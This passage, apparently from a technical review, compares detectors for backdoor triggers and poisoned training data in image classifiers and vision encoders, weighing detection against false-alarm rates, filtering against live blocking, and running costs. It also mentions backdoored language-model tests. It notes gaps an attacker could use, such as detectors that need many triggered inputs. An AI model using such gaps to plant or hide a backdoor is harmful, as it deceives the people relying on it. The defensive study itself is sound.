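The example holds the two rates fixed, but both can change with the amount of poison. The averages combine six attacks at a poison rate of 10% with Adaptive-Blend at 1%. For Adaptive-Blend alone, PSBD caught 98.2% of poisoned images and flagged 18.4% of clean ones. At those rates, it would make 491 correct flags and 9,108 false ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be right.

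The total number of flags also doesn't reliably indicate whether the data are poisoned at all. It is 7,229 at a poison rate of 1% and 6,800 with no poison, and ordinary variation between data sets could easily produce that difference.

### Discarding training images and blocking live inputs

When filtering training data, a defender can often tolerate thousands of false alarms. In the example with 1% poison, 42,768 clean images remain, probably enough to train a good classifier. Filtering also happens before anyone uses the network, so nobody is waiting for a decision about a particular picture.

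The defender should still check which images the filter removes. Losing 6,120 clean images at random would do little damage, but they could include every real airplane in CIFAR-10. In the example with 10% poison, the filter also misses 30 poisoned images. These make up about 0.08% of the remaining data, close to the 0.1% that can be enough for a patch attack.

A system that blocked live inputs at PSBD's false positive rate would reject about one legitimate image in seven, so a traffic-sign classifier would ignore many real signs. Triggered images are also likely to be much rarer in live traffic than in a poisoned training set. Suppose 100 of a million inputs carry the trigger. A detector that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of clean images would block 95 triggered images and 9,999 clean ones. Its false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of its blocks to be correct, and measuring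 a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean images.

Some detectors also become reliable only after processing enough images. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn must process about 50 triggered images in live use before it can reliably detect more of them. An attacker who has to fool the network only once could succeed long before that.

### Missed images that do not trigger the backdoor

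*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a live detector that needs no reference images. It is designed for pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other systems to use. Many users download these encoders from third parties and have no access to the original training data.

BackdoorIDS divides an image into a 16×16 grid and masks the squares one at a time in random order, recording the embedding after each step until three quarters of the image is hidden. The embedding of a clean image should change gradually, while that of a triggered image should barely change until the masks disable the trigger, and then jump. BackdoorIDS multiplies the average distance among the first five embeddings by a constant to get a radius, then uses that radius to group the whole series. It flags the image if there is more than one group.

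Across five tests, BackdoorIDS caught 83% to 97% of triggered images but also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. Accuracy on house numbers fell from 79.1% to 65.7% when each blocked image was counted as an error. Huang and colleagues set the constant to 5 for smaller encoders and 50 for large ones, but a defender would still need clean images to find out how many false alarms either value causes. In one test, a coarser 8×8 grid reduced false alarms from 25.8% to 6.7% but also reduced the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%.

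Huang and colleagues compared it with DeDe, a detector that trains on a separate collection of images and flags inputs that it reconstructs poorly. On an encoder inside a system that describes photographs, DeDe caught 7% of triggered images and flagged 30% of clean ones. Huang and colleagues argue that DeDe depends heavily on how closely its training images resemble the encoder's, but they did not repeat the test with better-matched images. They also suggest that complex photographs are harder to reconstruct.

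BackdoorIDS had its lowest detection rate against an attack called Drupe, tested on traffic signs, where it caught 523 of 632 triggered images. Huang and colleagues found that the backdoor worked on 89.5% of the caught images but only 49.0% of the missed ones. About half of the 109 misses were therefore harmless in live use, because the network did not give them the attacker's label.

This pattern makes sense for a detector that looks for the trigger's control over the embedding, since there is little to detect when the trigger has no effect. The miss rate was 17%, but Huang and colleagues report that only 7.6% of all triggered images both passed the detector and activated the backdoor. (Multiplying their separate figures gives 8.4%.) A defender should measure this smaller share as well, because attacks can succeed at very different rates against two detectors with the same miss rate.

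Other evaluations leave such cases out. In their language-model tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply. For filtering, however, a poisoned image that fails to activate the current backdoor may still be harmful, because it has a trigger and a false label, and the next network trained on it could learn from both.

### Running costs

The fastest detectors take little more computation than one ordinary prediction. On MNIST, Jin and colleagues measured 2.7 milliseconds per image for kernel density and 230 milliseconds for weight noise. At those speeds, 50,000 images would take a little over two minutes with kernel density and more than three hours with weight noise. Either is acceptable for a filter that runs once, but 230 milliseconds per image could be too slow for a live system.

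The gap narrows for larger networks. On the face-recognition network, kernel density took about 40 milliseconds and weight noise about 430, compared with 7 to 8 for a prediction. Local intrinsic dimensionality rose from 1.8 milliseconds on MNIST to about 200 on faces, partly because it uses features from several layers. These times exclude preparation, such as making the altered networks.

Attribution took about 120 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor, compared with 3 for STRIP. Reducing the number of weight changes from 2,000 to 250 would cut this to about 15 milliseconds with little loss in detection. These times are averages over 12,000 images processed together. To screen images one at a time, a defender would have to repeat the weight changes for each image or store every altered network. The 18-layer network has about 11 million weights, so 2,000 copies would need roughly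 90 gigabytes of storage and 250 copies about 11 gigabytes.

BackdoorIDS took about 30 milliseconds on small images. On the photograph-description system it took 3.2 seconds, about a third of the 9.9 seconds the system itself needed to respond.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast feature-based detector first and attribution only on the images it flags. If the first detector flags 5% of inputs, attribution adds an average of 6 milliseconds per input instead of 120. Requiring both detectors to agree would also reduce false alarms. With a 5% false positive rate for each, the combined rate would be 0.25% if their errors were independent. Nobody has measured whether they are, and any triggered image that the first detector misses never reaches the second.
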